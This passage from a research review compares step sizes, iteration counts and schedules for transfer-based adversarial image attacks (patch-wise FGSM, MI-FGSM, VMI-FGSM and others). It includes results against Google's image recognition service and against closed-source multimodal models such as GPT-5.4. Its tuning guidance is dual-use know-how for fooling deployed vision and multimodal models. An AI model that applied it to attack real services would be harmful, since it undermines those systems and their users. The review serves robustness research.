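In the same study, 29.6% of the basic iterative method's images fooled Inception-v4, compared with 38.0% of FGSM's. The figure in the first row is close to FGSM's, which suggests that the larger step alone recovers most of what the small steps lost. Most of the improvement beyond that comes from the push.

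The other ablations show where the method stops helping:

- Increasing β from 1 to 10 generally improved transfer, but it made little difference to an attack with momentum and could weaken one with random resizing.
- With the step fixed at 16 levels, going from 5 to 30 iterations changed average success on undefended networks only from 55.2% to 53.8%.
- The best area for averaging was 3 by 3 pixels for undefended targets and 7 by 7 for defended ones of the kind in the table.

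Gao and colleagues justify the method partly by arguing that clipping wastes gradient information. Their example is a linear model, whose output rises less after a clipped step than after an unclipped one. But the unclipped point is outside the limit, and clipping a sign step does no harm when the loss is linear. The smooth patches explain the gains more convincingly, especially since the best patch size depends on the target. Patches should also survive resizing better than fine noise, which may be why the attack did so well on DenseNet-161, the only network here that required smaller images. It reached 61.7% on that network in the main comparison, against 45.8% for MI-FGSM.

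A follow-up, *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), tested targeted attacks with 20 iterations and values of β from 1 to 20. Any β above 3 improved transfer by a large margin. But with ResNet-50 as the target, one version did better at β = 10 than at 20.

### Do large steps prevent overfitting?

Wu and colleagues offer overfitting as only "one possible explanation" of their result. They suggest that with small steps, extra iterations fit the image more closely to the source model, while large steps make the attack explore areas that depend less on any one model. Their results with steps of 5 levels support this. Four such steps are enough to reach the limit of 20, so a failure to reach it can't explain why further iterations made the results worse.

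Another of their experiments tested the related idea that fine detail in the source's loss surface hurts transfer. They smoothed out this detail by averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each iteration. Even with large steps (20 steps of 15 levels in both cases), smoothing raised top-five targeted success on ResNet-152 from 28.1% to 56.8% for one pair of source networks.

Xie and colleagues came closer to testing overfitting over time. They set a random tenth of the pixels to zero before computing each gradient, so the attack could not rely on exact details of the image. With this change, the attack's success rate on defended networks no longer fell in long runs and was 15.5 percentage points higher after 200 iterations than after ten.

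But Gao and colleagues found in their follow-up that enlarging the step, for example with β = 4, also raised the average success rate on the source networks. If larger steps helped only by fitting the sources less closely, that rate would not have risen. The simpler explanation is that steps of ε/T had left many pixels well short of the limit, making the attack weak even on its own sources.

In one case from the same paper, fitting the source networks more closely improved transfer. Dividing the class scores by 1.5 before computing the loss keeps the gradient from shrinking once the attack is nearly successful. Over the whole image set, this lowered the total targeted loss (lower is better for the attack) from 62 to 18 on the five source networks, and from 4,355 to 3,872 on a sixth network that the attack had not used. In one of the paper's examples with only one source network, the same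 change made transfer worse.

Large steps seem to help both by using more of the perturbation limit and by passing over peaks that only the source model has. The experiments don't show how much each contributes. A direct test would compare step sizes while holding the final perturbation size constant.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the second effect. It bounds the attack's error on an unseen target by three main terms: the error on the sources, how sharply that error rises when the image changes slightly, and how differently the sources and targets respond to attack. A broad region of successful images is therefore better than a narrow one. An attack with a large fixed step can't settle in a narrow region, so using one is a crude way to avoid such regions, but the bound doesn't determine which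 step size to use.

### Seven attacks with different best settings

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, varied the settings of seven attacks at a limit of 16/255, using 10,000 ImageNet images and VGG-16 as the source. The table gives average success rates over the test networks. The default is ten steps of 1.6/255. The last two columns also use ten steps, but the steps shrink over time.

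| Attack | Default | Best setting | Logarithmic schedule | Exponential schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 36.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% | 37.8% |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 55.6% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Look-ahead momentum (NI-FGSM) | 57.4% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| Patch-wise (PI-FGSM) | 60.2% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 52.1% |
| Averaged momentum (EMI-FGSM) | 65.0% | 67.1% | 65.9% | 63.8% |
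| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 69.5% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 71.1% |
| Precomputed momentum (GIMI-FGSM) | 60.7% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 58.8% |

The best number of iterations differed widely between attacks. The basic iterative method got worse with more iterations, while GIMI-FGSM did best with five. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, kept improving up to 20 iterations, the most tested. Slightly larger steps helped several of the momentum attacks but harmed the patch-wise attack.

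The exponential schedule makes the first step about 10 levels and each later step 37% as long as the one before. It improved MI-FGSM by 4.3 points but worsened the patch-wise attack by 8.1, which shows that the best setting depends on the method. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test steps as large as those used by Wu and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. Under both schedules the steps add up to exactly ε, and in the separate step-size test they scaled ε/T only by factors from 0.8 to 1.2.

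Tuning also helped against a deployed system, Google's image recognition service. Five attacks averaged 23.6% success on 100 images with the default settings and 35.2% after Zhang and colleagues adjusted the settings.

### Defaults and iteration counts in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the old default step size. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) runs MI-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6/255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes the same settings as common practice for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, the review keeps the step size but runs 300 iterations. Together, those steps can cover 30 times the perturbation limit, so the original reason for the step size no longer applies.

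There is good evidence for longer runs. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), one targeted attack combining momentum, smoothing and random resizing succeeded on 16.3% of images after ten iterations, 66.9% after 100 and 74.9% after 400. Wu and colleagues had found that long runs of small steps hurt transfer, but their attack did not vary the image at random. Random resizing may prevent the same kind of overfitting that Xie and colleagues' random zeros prevent.

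More iterations do not help indefinitely. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported targeted attacks on six commercial models that process images and text, GPT-5.4 among them. With 100 image pairs per model and all other settings fixed, average success was:

| Iterations | Average success |
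|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% |
| 300 | 85.5% |
| 400 | 82.5% |
| 500 | 84.5% |

The gain up to 300 iterations is clear. The later differences are 18 and 6 of 600 attempts, which is weak evidence of overfitting, although success fell on all six models between 300 and 400 iterations.

Ten iterations can be enough for untargeted attacks. The attack on normally trained networks in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) improved quickly over the first seven iterations and only slightly after that.

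*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, recommends running an attack until its success rate levels off, but notes that a real attacker can't know the best stopping point in advance. The same is true of the best step size. An attacker can tune both on a third model, but the results of Xie and colleagues suggest that this will favour steps that are too large if the third model is undefended and the target is defended.
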